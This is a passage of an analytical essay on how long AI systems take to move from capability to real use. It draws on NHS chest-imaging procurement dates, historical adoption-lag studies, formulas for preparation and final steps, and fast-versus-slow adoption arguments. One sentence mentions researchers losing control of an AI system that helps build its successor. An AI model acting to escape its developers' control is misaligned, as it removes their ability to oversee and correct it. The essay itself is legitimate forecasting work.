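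GATE does include adjustment costs, which make it disproportionately expensive to build factories, data centres and other capital quickly. These slow the planner down, but it can still build faster by paying more if the reward is high enough. Minimum friction is delay that money can't shorten, such as the three years a hospital needs to observe three years of screening results. A model that treats every friction as a cost therefore almost guarantees that very valuable AI spreads very quickly.

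Human workers also have to move out of automated tasks, and GATE offers two extremes for how fast they do. By default, they move to the remaining tasks immediately, which *GATE* calls a relatively aggressive assumption about the pace of economic change. In the alternative, they never move, and the tasks that still need humans hold back the economy as much as possible. Retraining that takes two years would fall between these settings, but users can't choose it in the published version. Comparing the two extremes shows how much labour mobility matters but doesn't give an estimate of the delay.

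Epoch AI lists several other omissions that affect deployment dates. The model leaves out rules that reserve work for human lawyers or judges and companies that delay releases for competitive reasons, both of which would make deployment later. It also leaves out companies that rush releases to compete, which could make deployment earlier, and shortages of training data, which would delay the capability itself. A user who wants a date for a regulated profession would have to add the legal delay separately.

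### AI 2027: the developer as adopter

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is mainly about a single adopter. A fictional AI company uses its best systems for its own research, and releases some of them to the public only later or in weaker versions. The scenario's pace depends on when a "superhuman coder" starts working inside the company. The AI Futures Project's later timelines model has a similar milestone, an AI that could take over all of an AI project's coding.

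For these milestones, the gap between capability and use is close to zero because the company that builds the system is also its first user and doesn't need to procure it. Adding McKinsey's 6 to 25 years to the date of the superhuman coder would therefore wrongly put AI companies' automation of their own programming in the 2030s or later. The scenario describes effects on other employers as part of a story, but it gives no distribution of adoption times that a forecaster could reuse.

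A hospital has to add the wait for a public release. It cannot shorten that wait, but it can prepare in the meantime, so the release delay goes inside the maximum:

T = max(D + release delay, s + A) + m

A company might have a system working internally at month 24 and release it to customers at month 30. A hospital that starts preparing today and needs 18 months will be ready before the release. If its final steps take six months once it has the system, it goes live at month 36, six months later than if the company had released the system immediately. A hospital that needs 30 months to prepare, followed by the same final steps, also goes live at month 36, but the release delay makes no difference because it would still have been preparing until month 30.

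## How long do adoption and procurement take in practice?

A forecaster needs figures for A and m to use the formula T = max(D, s + A) + m, but hardly anyone has published either. Most published figures are observed gaps between two events that were easy to date. These gaps range from 54 days to more than a century, partly because researchers chose different events.

### Where the clock starts and stops

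The measured adoption lag depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count from 1973 and find that countries adopted the personal computer after 14 years on average. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) dates its invention to 1962, which would make the average lag 25 years.

The starting point can also vary within a single study. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for electric cars from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype, and the lag for 4G mobile networks from 2009, when a network opened to paying customers in Norway. The average lag is 37 years for electric cars and two years for 4G. Much of the 37 years was development time, since a prototype still has to be turned into a product that people can buy.

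The end point matters just as much. NHS England announced its chest-imaging programme in June 2023, and there are several correct answers to the question of how long adoption took:

- The first trust was using its tool after 10 or 11 months. The two evaluations by Ramsay and colleagues differ on whether this was in April or May 2024.
- Half of the 66 trusts in the programme were using their tools after somewhere between 17 and 24 months.
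- Every trust in England should have a tool after about six years, if the government meets the 2029 target in the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*.

The first answer applies to a risk that begins with the first user. Estimating the effect on radiologists' workloads requires the second or third.

Deployment can also be reversed. One of three NHS evaluators interviewed in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) describes a trust that had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. A count of trusts that have ever gone live would still include that trust.

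### The bias from counting only finished deployments

By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using their tools. Of those, 24 had started by November 2024, 17 months after the announcement, so the median delay among the 43 was at most 17 months. The median for all 66 was more than 17 months, because fewer than half had started by then. Leaving out the 23 trusts that were still waiting makes adoption look faster than it was, and those trusts could turn out to be much slower than the rest.

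The bias is worst for new technologies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. Those adopters all took less than three years, so their average delay would be under three years even if the other 47% never used it.

Leaving out products that have not yet peaked can also create a false trend. In the data of Kohli and colleagues, products launched later took less time to reach peak sales, with a correlation of −0.61 between launch year and time to peak. But this correlation excludes the video recorder, CD player, personal computer and mobile phone, because their sales had not yet peaked. The mobile phone was launched in 1983 and the sales data ended in 1992, so it could only have been included if its sales had peaked within nine years. Some of the apparent acceleration may be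 real, but we can't tell how much from this correlation.

Researchers may also have more trouble studying the slowest adopters. Two of the 12 NHS networks did not take part in the 2025 evaluation by Ramsay and colleagues. One had joined the programme late, and the other had no capacity to participate because it was struggling with implementation.

A forecaster can avoid much of this bias by recording unfinished cases as "longer than 24 months" instead of dropping them, and by reporting the share of all adopters that had finished by each date instead of an average over those that had finished. In the NHS programme, 36% of trusts had finished by 17 months and 65% by 24 months.

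Repeated surveys of firms can be used in a similar way. Suppose 10% of firms use an AI system after two years and 20% after three. Then about one in nine of the firms that were not using it at two years started during the third year, or more than that if other firms stopped using it.

### Two centuries of technologies

The longest records cover whole countries. Comin and Hobijn, whose 47-year average appeared earlier, obtained usable estimates for about two thirds of 1,278 technology-country pairs. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average alone is a poor guide to any particular case.

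They did not look up the year in which each country first used each technology. They inferred it from the shape of the country's usage curve. A simplified version of the equation, which Fink and colleagues also set out, is

log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − invention year − lag) + error

The second logarithm is taken of the number of years since the country adopted the technology. It increases by 0.69 from year one to year two, but by only 0.05 from year 20 to year 21. A curve that rises steeply and then bends therefore suggests recent adoption, while a nearly straight one suggests that the country adopted the technology long ago. Researchers can use the curve's shape to estimate lags for periods with patchy records, but if a subsidy or a war bends the curve, the estimated adoption date could be wrong.

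The estimates are too rough to measure short lags. Fink and colleagues discarded imprecise results and any that put adoption more than ten years before invention, which left 57% of 2,233 combinations of country and technology. At least a tenth of the remaining countries still appear to have adopted 4G a year or more before it was introduced. An error of a few years hardly matters for mechanised spindles, which took an average of 117 years to spread, but it can exceed the average lag for 4G, which is two years.

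Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their abstract gives a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second figure does not match their detailed results, in which the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with averages of seven and two years. Weighting each technology's average by its number of countries gives:

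| Technologies invented | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 55 years |
| 1950 or later | 17 years |
| After 2000 (3G and 4G only) | 5 years |

Adoption lags have become much shorter, but it's hard to say how short they are now. Across the whole period, a technology's lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later it was invented, which halves the lag every 62 years. In advanced economies, the lag halves only about once a century. For inventions since 1990, it falls by 5.7% a year, which would halve it every 12 years.

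A forecaster shouldn't extend that last trend to AI. It rests on three generations of mobile network, and each could reuse some of the masts and sites built for the one before. It also measures how many people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Because the data end in 2023, no country could show a 4G lag of more than 14 years.

Comin and Hobijn found that differences between technologies explain 54% of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries explain 18%. Someone forecasting the use of AI in Brazilian hospitals would therefore probably learn more from how long hospitals took to adopt other software than from how long Brazil took to adopt tractors.

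However, these lags can't be used as values of A. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a new production method becomes cheaper to adopt as the world's best technology moves further ahead of it, and a producer adopts it once the expected profits cover the cost. Part of the lag therefore comes from a decision to wait, which belongs in s. The lag also describes the most advanced methods in use in a country, not those of the typical user. Fink and colleagues estimate that after adoption, developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

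### From finished product to first real sales

Kohli and colleagues measured a narrower gap for 32 household products sold in the United States: the time from the last patent filed before launch to the first year of substantial sales, which they call the incubation time. The average was 8.3 years and the median was seven. Incubation took five years or less for 44% of the products and more than ten for about a third. The electric knife took less than a year, and the dishwasher took 23 years.

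Their reasons for the wait are a useful checklist for AI. A developer may still be improving the product, lack money to promote it, need legal approval, or hold it back to protect sales of an older product. Customers may lack the necessary infrastructure, be tied to an existing contract, or expect the product to get better and cheaper. A company selling AI through a website avoids most manufacturing and distribution problems, but its customers can still have old contracts and good reasons to wait.

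All 32 products eventually succeeded, so the average leaves out products that people never bought in large numbers, which makes it too short as an estimate of L. The patent date is also a doubtful capability date because some products were still changing afterwards, and using it probably makes the average too long.

Incubation times did not shorten over the decades covered (their correlation with launch year was 0.02). The sample of 32 products is probably too small, and its incubation times too varied, to detect the gradual decline that Fink and colleagues found in advanced economies. Much of the worldwide decline they found came from developing countries, which Kohli and colleagues didn't study.

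Products that took a long time to get started also tended to take a long time to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation falls to about 0.54 without the dishwasher, which took another 49 years to peak once it got started. The same obstacles, such as a high price or a complicated product, can slow both stages. A forecaster who treats early and late adoption delays as independent will therefore make the range of total times too narrow.

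### Hospitals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates three to five extra years for diagnostic systems. The only source it cites for this is a 2022 Brookings article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis on why health care was slow to adopt AI, which is too old to cover hospitals' experience with recent systems. The estimate is better treated as an informed judgement than as a measurement, because no list of systems and dates supports it.

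The NHS programme provides actual dates. NHS England expected networks to sign contracts five months after the June 2023 announcement and trusts to begin using the tools a month later. Ramsay and colleagues followed three networks closely. In months from the announcement, their progress was:

| Network | Contracts signed | Tools went live |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5 | from 6 |
| First to sign | 9 | 15 to 18 |
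| Second to sign | 11 | 13 to 18 |
| Third to sign | 15 | 19 |

Contracts were four to ten months late, a range that Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) also gives. The first live use then came two to six months after signing, instead of the planned one month. The first network to sign wasn't the first to go live, so the contract date alone is a weak predictor of the deployment date.

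Under current British rules, the statutory bidding and waiting periods total only about five weeks, so the law explains little of the 9 to 15 months before contracts were signed. Ramsay and colleagues attribute the delay partly to imaging networks having no authority to sign for their member trusts. Some networks appointed a lead trust to handle contracting while others left each trust to complete its own, and these arrangements delayed preparation by several weeks. Panel members also received large amounts of technical paperwork, so some networks had each person score only the criteria they understood. Staff did this work during the busy winter period.

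Better preparation could have removed some of the delay. Trusts had to supply figures on their existing performance before they could receive the money, and seven of the ten networks in the 2025 evaluation struggled to produce them quickly because the data sat in several systems. Trusts could fix that before choosing an AI tool. According to the Nuffield Trust interview, some hospitals gave project management to clinicians or IT staff who already had other duties, and relying on these non-specialists sometimes delayed live use.

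The tools already existed when the programme began, so the trusts did the preparation and the final steps one after the other. The time from the announcement to first use is therefore a rough estimate of A + m. It was 13 to 19 months in the three networks.

The split between m and A is less certain. Most of the two to six months after the contract belongs in m, though trusts could have prepared some of the local approvals earlier. Part of the contracting time also belongs in m. A reasonable guess is three to nine months for m and six to fourteen months for A.

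It's not obvious whether other hospitals would be faster or slower. The trusts in the programme had central funding, shared templates and weekly national meetings, which most hospitals buying AI alone would not have. But many of the staff were doing this for the first time, and the networks were all buying at once.

In June 2026, three years after the funding announcement, the UK government described the chest X-ray tools as available in half of England's trusts. This fits the lower end of the three-to-five-year estimate, but the match may be a coincidence. The original programme funded 66 of the 124 acute trusts, which may be why the share stopped near half. The three years also start from the funding announcement, which came after the tools had reached the market. The gap for a typical trust would be longer if measured from the first research system that matched a radiologist.

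### The American military

The shortest delay was 54 days, from the order to create GenAI.mil to its launch. GenAI.mil is an internal website that gives US Department of War staff access to commercial AI chatbots. It later reached 1.7 million users.

The 54 days are closer to A + m for an organisation whose leaders had decided the project was urgent. They are not an observed gap L, because they are counted from the order, when the chatbots already existed. The whole project took less time than the three to six months that Courtney, the naval officer quoted earlier, gives for routine authorisation to run software on military networks. Either the approval went much faster than usual or somebody had done part of it beforehand.

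User counts also don't measure how much people's work depends on a tool. They include both an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email and an analyst who has rebuilt a planning process around it. The employee needs little beyond an account, while the analyst may need access to classified data, new procedures and evidence that the answers are reliable. The launch of a general chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how long it takes to adopt AI in targeting or logistics.

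The department's January 2026 target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release is not a measured delay, but it would be a reasonable optimistic value of m for adding a new model to a platform that already has approval. For a system that needs fresh authorisation, Courtney's three to six months is the better starting point, and some systems take longer.

### Individuals and firms

According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached about half the population in three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Even McKinsey's fastest adoption curve takes about five years to reach half. But trying a chatbot requires much less than automating a work activity, so McKinsey's curve could still be right for the automation of work.

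For an individual, A and m are close to zero, since opening an account takes minutes. Most people who waited two years to try a chatbot spent almost none of that time preparing. They hadn't heard of it, saw no use for it or didn't want it, so the delay belongs in s. Entering two years as A would wrongly imply that they could have avoided the delay by preparing early.

Adoption lags for firms fall somewhere between those for individuals and hospitals, depending on what counts as adoption. A survey that counts one employee's use will produce shorter lags than one that asks whether the firm has put AI into a regular production process. If large firms adopt first, adoption will also be higher when measured as the share of workers in firms that use AI than as the share of firms that use it.

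Most published examples of larger projects are failures. The global bank described earlier abandoned its assistant after nine months of integration work. This shows that m can exceed nine months for a company with untidy data, however quickly its programmers build the first version, but it does not give a value for m because the project never reached deployment.

A firm can probably estimate its A and m better from its own records than from any survey. For each of their last few software systems, most large firms can find the dates when they approved the budget, signed the contract, passed the security review and gave staff access. Five such projects, including any the firm abandoned, would be a better basis than an average across countries or industries.

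### Plausible ranges for A and m

The ranges below combine the measured dates with judgement. They apply to adopters actively trying to deploy and exclude time spent waiting by choice.

| Setting | A | m | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a public chatbot | Close to zero | Minutes to days | Good for how quick it can be |
| Military chatbot, urgent order | Weeks | Weeks | One case, 54 days in total |
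| Military software needing new authorisation | 1 to 12 months | 3 to 12 months | Weak: one officer's account for m, judgement for A |
| Hospital imaging AI with central funding | 6 to 14 months | 3 to 9 months | Good for the total in three NHS networks, weak for the split |
| Hospital imaging AI without central funding | 6 to 36 months | 3 to 12 months | Weak: extended from the NHS cases |
| Large firm changing a core process | 3 to 24 months | 3 to 12 months | Poor: a few examples and judgement |

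The studies of countries and household products have no row because their lags mix preparation with development, waiting and the spread from first users to later ones. They are more useful for checking economy-wide forecasts. For example, a forecast that a new production technology will be heavily used in most countries within two years implies faster adoption than anything in Fink and colleagues' results except 4G coverage.

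Adding the ends of the ranges in the table gives too wide a range for the total. For the funded hospital, the two low values add up to nine months and the two high values to 23, but the three networks took 13 to 19. If m is at the low end because a hospital counts most of its contracting as preparation, A has to be near the high end.

Suppose such a hospital is waiting for a system that is 24 months away. If it starts preparing only when the system arrives, it goes live between month 37 and month 43. If it starts today, even 14 months of preparation will be finished before the system arrives, and it goes live between month 27 and month 33. The ten-month difference in this example is larger than the uncertainty in m, so before refining the estimate of the final steps, it is worth finding out whether the hospital has started preparing.

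### Data for the warning-time test

To check whether earlier preparation shortens the observed gap, a researcher needs three dates for each adopter: when useful preparation began, when the system became available and when real use started. None of these studies reports all three for enough adopters.

The average adoption lag for mobile networks fell from eight years for 2G to seven for 3G and two for 4G. Operators could see each new generation coming, so early preparation may explain the fall. But they could also reuse equipment, and the 4G data cover too short a period to include slow adopters. Either would make the average lag fall even if no operator had prepared early.

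The history of the zipper is a reason not to use publicity as a measure of preparation. According to Kohli and colleagues, inventors patented the first zipper in 1893 and the modern version in 1913. Clothing makers therefore had 20 years' notice that somebody was working on the idea, but sales still did not take off until the 1930s.

The NHS could run a better test by comparing trusts' go-live dates with the dates on which they standardised their systems, assembled their baseline data and agreed common approval forms. All 66 trusts in the first programme heard about the money at about the same time, but some were better prepared. For example, one network already had a common IT system. Trusts in the same network bought the same tool and shared staff, so the number of independent cases is closer to 12 than 66, which is enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

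The expansion to the rest of England by 2029 is a second opportunity. A trust that learned of the plan in 2026 and receives its tool in 2028 has about two years to prepare. Because the tools already exist, the date the trust can first obtain one would have to stand in for the capability date. The time from that date to live use should fall towards the three to nine months estimated for m if trusts use the notice well, but stay closer to the 13 to 19 months of the first programme if they wait.

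The later trusts will also have more mature tools and can learn from their neighbours, which could shorten the gap even without early preparation. The useful comparison is therefore between later trusts that receive the same tool in the same year but began preparing at different times. NHS England would need to start recording when each trust begins preparing now, because staff are unlikely to remember in 2029 when their hospital started cleaning its data.

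## Can AI shorten its own adoption, and does the delay recur with each model?

The English hospitals that took 13 to 19 months to start using AI on chest scans were installing their first tool. When the supplier releases a better version, a hospital may be able to install it within weeks, or it may have to repeat the procurement and testing. The difference matters a great deal if new models appear every few months. AI may also become good enough to do most of the adoption work itself, which could make even a first installation quick.

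### Paying once or every time

Suppose a new model appears every six months, starting at month 24. The hospital in the running example needs 18 months of preparation and six months of final steps. It starts preparing today, so it is using the first model by month 30. The table shows when it would start using later models under three assumptions:

- Full repeat: the hospital repeats all 24 months of work for each model it adopts, one project at a time, and always picks the newest model available.
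- Final steps only: the preparation lasts, but each model needs another six months of testing and approval.
- Update channel: the first installation opens a channel through which later models arrive as updates, and each update needs one month of checks.

| Model released (month) | Full repeat | Final steps only | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 54 | 36 | 31 |
| 36 | skipped | 42 | 37 |
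| 42 | skipped | 48 | 43 |
| 48 | skipped | 54 | 49 |
| 54 | 78 | 60 | 55 |

If the full delay recurs with each model, the hospital skips three models in a row, and by month 54 the model it is about to replace is 30 months old. With a channel, its model is never more than seven months old. If only the final steps recur, the hospital just about keeps up. If models appeared every three months and staff could test only one at a time, the hospital would have to skip every other model.

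For a capability that will arrive through a channel, the deployment date is

T = max(D, C) + u

where C is the time until the channel opens and u is the time needed to check an update. If the capability is 60 months away and the channel is already open, the hospital has it in use at month 61. If it had to start from scratch when the capability appeared, it would go live at month 84.

The hospital can open the channel with a much weaker model than the one it is waiting for, so it doesn't have to write a specification for a product nobody has seen. The American military's GenAI.mil site could serve as such a channel.

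But a channel only helps with better versions of what the hospital already allows AI to do. Permission to flag shadows on an X-ray doesn't cover ordering a biopsy. If one model in five needs new permissions and the full 24 months of work, while the others need one month, the average delay is 5.6 months. That average isn't much use, because no model takes 5.6 months and the ones that take 24 are probably those that matter most. A forecaster should ask whether the capability needs access or authority that the hospital hasn't yet given to AI.

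### Upgrades in earlier technologies

Pae and Lehmann (2003), in *Multigeneration innovation diffusion*, studied how people adopted successive generations of 45 technologies in 15 industries, including memory chips and steelmaking. The longer the time between two generations, the more slowly people adopted the newer one. Pae and Lehmann attribute this to resistance to upgrading, which slows early adoption. Once adoption is under way, people copy one another more than they did with the previous generation.

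This pattern suggests that new AI models, which arrive only months apart, should spread quickly, but the short interval may not itself cause fast adoption. A steelmaker that has bought a furnace built to last decades has good reason to put off buying another, and an industry with such customers probably gets new generations less often. If so, shorter intervals wouldn't speed up adoption unless upgrading also became cheaper. Replacing the model in an existing application is cheap, while giving an AI agent control of a new process may require as much reorganisation as installing a new furnace.

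Pae and Lehmann also found that early in a technology's life, the interval between generations combined with the average past pattern gave better predictions than the technology's own first sales figures. A forecaster with only three months of data on a new model may therefore predict its adoption better from how quickly users moved to earlier models than from that data.

User counts can be misleading because they mix upgrades with first-time adoption. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* extends the Bass curve to several generations and, unlike the earlier Norton–Bass model, separates the two groups. Suppose 900 of a new model's first 1,000 business customers already had the old one and took a month to upgrade, while the other 100 took 24 months to adopt AI for the first time. The average delay is 3.3 months, which greatly understates the delay for a firm that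 has never used AI.

### What a tenfold speed-up would save

Now suppose AI makes both development and preparation ten times faster but can't shorten the final steps. D falls from 24 months to 2.4, A falls from 18 to 1.8, and m stays at six. A hospital that starts preparing today goes live after

T = max(2.4, 1.8) + 6 = 8.4 months

instead of 30. That is 3.6 times sooner, not ten times. The final steps were 20% of the total and are now 71%. The table compares this with other speed-ups, in months from today.

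| What gets faster | Hospital prepares from today | Hospital waits for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 48 |
| Development, ten times | 24 | 26.4 |
| Development and preparation, ten times | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| The same, and final steps twice as fast | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Everything, ten times | 3 | 4.8 |

Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Once development and preparation are ten times faster, making them instantaneous would save the early starter only 2.4 more months, while halving the final steps would save three months. Starting early also matters less, because its advantage falls from 18 months to 1.8.

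The disagreement between people who expect fast adoption and people who expect slow adoption is largely about whether those six months are really fixed.

### The case for fast adoption

Ordinary technologies spread slowly partly because people have to decide to buy them and learn to use them. Supporters of the fast view argue that neither step would hold back an AI system that could do nearly every part of a job better and more cheaply than a person. They compare it to a highly skilled immigrant, who can find work within weeks because employers already have roles to fill. The system could read the hospital's procedures, write the code that connects it to the image archive and answer the security officer's questions. It could also start its own companies, so that no existing firm would have to choose it.

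*Lab vs. Life*, a post on the Second Thoughts blog, suggests two more arguments supporters could make. Earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs, but AI might adapt itself to the job. And a few early adopters, such as start-ups or countries with little regulation, might outcompete everyone who waits.

Sceptics respond that competition doesn't stop regulators from being slow, because the cost falls on the businesses they regulate. Their example is nuclear power, which they say could have been far cheaper under better rules. Supporters of the fast view reply that nuclear power was never cheap enough to force countries to adopt it, whereas AI that replaced millions of paid workers would be. They also object that the argument from slow past adoption is too broad, because it applies to smartphones as well as to AI, and a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to add five years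 or fifty.

The immigrant comparison is good, but it depends on employers already having a way to hire people. A hospital can take on a human radiologist fairly quickly because licensing, insurance, payroll and supervision are in place. Before using its first AI radiologist, the hospital would have to settle who is liable for a missed cancer and who can overrule the system, but the hundredth could start almost at once. So the fast view may be right about later AI workers but too optimistic about the first.

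AI that can do most of a job will probably also arrive before AI that can do all of it. The hospital has to reorganise to use the earlier kind, since its staff must do the rest of the job. The fast view is most convincing for new firms that work entirely on computers, because they have no old process to change and no equipment to wait for.

### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will have little effect. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, and each stage has its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life* explains that their last stage is diffusion, in which organisations change their processes and structures, and laws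 and norms change too.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives safety as one of the main reasons AI is adopted slowly. It cites a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A more capable AI could have written the software faster, but the hospitals would still have had to find out whether it worked on their patients. AI could shorten that step by running the tool on old records first. This would catch some failures, though not those caused by how doctors respond to the alerts.

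Narayanan and Kapoor also give figures for the gap between trying AI and relying on it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe current use.

Developing the next version may also require real-world use of the current one. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed two decades of improvement on real roads. If each version needs lessons from deploying the previous one, the adoption delay becomes part of the next version's development time.

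Suppose development and deployment take six months each for every version. If laboratories can start each version without waiting for the last to be deployed, the fifth is developed after 30 months. If they have to wait, it takes 54 months. Making development ten times faster cuts the time to three months without the wait, but only to 27 months with it. This argument for the slow view, that laboratories must wait for deployment, is much stronger for driving or medicine than for programming, where AI can get a lot of feedback by running its own code.

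Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI company leaders, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Fitting AI into a hospital involves both kinds of task. A program can check whether two databases exchange files correctly, but there is no set of correct answers for how radiologists should divide their work with a machine.

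Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent, though. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should start there, then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing or whether regulators could work differently. In terms of the formula, they accept that m is large but want institutions to reduce it. A forecaster who shares their view should therefore not assume that today's m will still apply in ten years.

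### When faster progress causes more friction

The tenfold example assumed that faster progress leaves the final steps unchanged. Anton Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster progress would worsen frictions, which would then slow AI down. AI companies would have to grow so fast that they might lose the culture that made them inventive. They would also have to choose between using chips to serve customers and to develop the next model. Sudden change would frighten people and give politicians a reason to impose restrictions.

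The chip shortage is the easiest of these to quantify. If an AI agent can work on tasks twice as long and customers use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing power. In Leicht's example, a two-thirds fall in the price of AI over a year wouldn't fully offset that growth, and companies take years to expand chip production. The shortage lengthens D for the next model, while political backlash is more likely to lengthen m or stop some organisations from adopting at all.

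Leicht doesn't estimate the total effect, but the hospital example shows that friction can easily take away some of the gain and would have to grow more than fourfold to take away all of it. With development and preparation ten times faster, the hospital would go live at month 30 again only if the final steps grew from six months to 27.6. If backlash only doubled them, the hospital would go live after 14.4 months, still less than half the original time.

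Leicht also considers how AI might overcome these limits, for example by speeding up its own research or by helping people make more chips. He thinks developers are unlikely to avoid the frictions by keeping their best systems private, because investors will want to see results from real use.

Rapid adoption might also limit how many people ever adopt. *Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion* (Mellor, Mobilia and colleagues, 2015) adds opponents to the Bass model. In this model, undecided people may permanently turn against an innovation when they see others adopting it quickly. An innovation with a high adoption rate spreads faster but reaches fewer people than one with a low rate.

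A simplified version illustrates how large the effect could be. Interested people win over undecided ones at a rate of 1 per unit of time and adopt at a rate g. Each undecided person's risk of becoming an opponent equals the current rate of adoption in the population. If g is 0.1, 91% eventually adopt and 9% become opponents. If g is 0.5, only 53% adopt, 27% become opponents and the rest never take an interest. Opponents cause only part of the difference, because people in this model also stop recruiting once they adopt. The rates are invented, and the model leaves out competition, which might force a reluctant firm to adopt anyway.

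Firms may also hold back better AI for fear of what a hacker could do with it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm is organised to use AI, and λ is how much damage a breach would do. The first two terms are the benefit of using AI minus the cost of reorganising for it. The third is the chance of a breach times the damage. The damage grows with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems more access and authority.

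When λθ is above 1, the firm does best to spend α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. Its best level of deployment is then

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small increase in θ reduces this whenever θ is below λ. The benefit of AI grows in proportion to θ and the security burden only with its square root, so capability eventually wins, but the burden grows faster at first. Choi sets μ at 2 and bases λ on the relative cost of data breaches in each industry, which gives these levels of deployment:

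| Industry | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (λ = 0.71) | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Finance (λ = 1.25) | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| Healthcare (λ = 2) | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

Retailers use AI more widely with every improvement, but hospitals cut back until θ reaches 2. A retailer would accept an upgrade from a system with θ = 0.5 to one with θ = 2, while a bank or a hospital would keep the old system. On these numbers, a hospital would refuse any upgrade less than nine times as capable as its current system.

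If the hospital limited what a hacker could reach enough to lower λ from 2 to 1, its deployment at θ = 2 would rise from 1.00 to 2.17. If it gave each system only the access its task required, however capable the system was, the paradox would disappear. A hospital can do much of the work on these controls before the next model arrives, so that work belongs in A.

Choi's numbers are illustrative, and the model gives the extent of deployment, not a delay in months. It also leaves out rivals, who might push a firm into adopting a system it would otherwise reject. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. This suggests weak controls are common, but it doesn't show that more capable agents get more access, which is the assumption that produces the paradox.

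### Evidence that would separate the views

Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions about AI timelines from the same data. Records from organisations that have adopted several AI systems could settle more of this disagreement than further argument could.

The most useful record would show how long each step took with successive models. Suppose the hospital's first system needed 18 months of preparation and six months of final steps. A later system also required new permissions but needed only two months of preparation. If the final steps still took six months, AI has sped up the technical work, but people still limit how quickly the system can be deployed. If the final steps fell to two weeks and failures didn't increase, that would be good evidence for the fast view. A simple update inside an existing channel wouldn't count as evidence,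 because both sides can expect it to be quick.

Hospitals also get better at adoption with practice, even without AI. A researcher could separate the effect of AI from that of practice by comparing organisations with similar experience that installed the same system in the same year, some using AI for the integration work and some not. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation, STABL, that plans to study bottlenecks of this kind.

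The fast view also predicts that new firms built around AI will quickly take customers from older ones wherever the law allows it. Translation would be a fairer test of this than medicine, because a new translation company needs few licences and no hospital. If new AI translation firms were still small several years after AI could do the whole job more cheaply, regulation or old software could not easily explain the delay.

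A researcher could test Choi's model by measuring how much firms expand their use of AI after a more capable AI system appears. Choi predicts a smaller increase, or even a fall, in industries where breaches are expensive, and predicts that this effect will be weaker among firms with good access controls. If well-protected hospitals cut back their use of AI as much as badly protected ones, something other than security is probably responsible.

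Leicht's claim is harder to test because AI progress and public attitudes change at the same time. Comparing regions with access to the same models would help. If the regions where employers adopt AI fastest later impose more restrictions and take longer to approve new systems, then m responds to the speed of adoption.

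## Whose adoption delay matters for risk?

A single user can misuse AI even if ordinary firms are slow to adopt it. Widespread job losses require many employers to adopt AI, and a software flaw may stay dangerous until nearly everyone who runs the software has fixed it. Risks inside an AI company, such as researchers losing control of a system that helps build its successor, don't depend on outside customers.

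A forecaster therefore has to decide whose delay matters before estimating how long it is.

### The first, the typical and the last of 100 actors

Suppose 100 independent actors could use a new capability. After the capability date, each needs one month that it can't shorten (the minimum friction, m), plus a further wait, exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 months. The further wait covers everything else, such as unfinished preparation or a lack of interest.

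An actor takes 25 months on average, but the first of the 100 takes an average of only 1.24 months. Each actor's delay is a fixed month plus a further wait that averages 24 months. As with the hospital's two waits, the rates add, so the shortest of the 100 further waits averages 24/100 = 0.24 months.

The median delay is 1 + 24 × ln 2, or about 18 months. The last actor takes far longer. When only one actor is left, it needs another 24 months on average. When two are left, the next one takes 12 months, and when three are left, 8 months. Adding all 100 of these waits gives

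average delay of the last actor = 1 + 24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 125 months

The table shows how these delays change with the assumptions, in months after the capability date.

| | First | Median | 90% have started | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2 | 18 | 55 | 125 |
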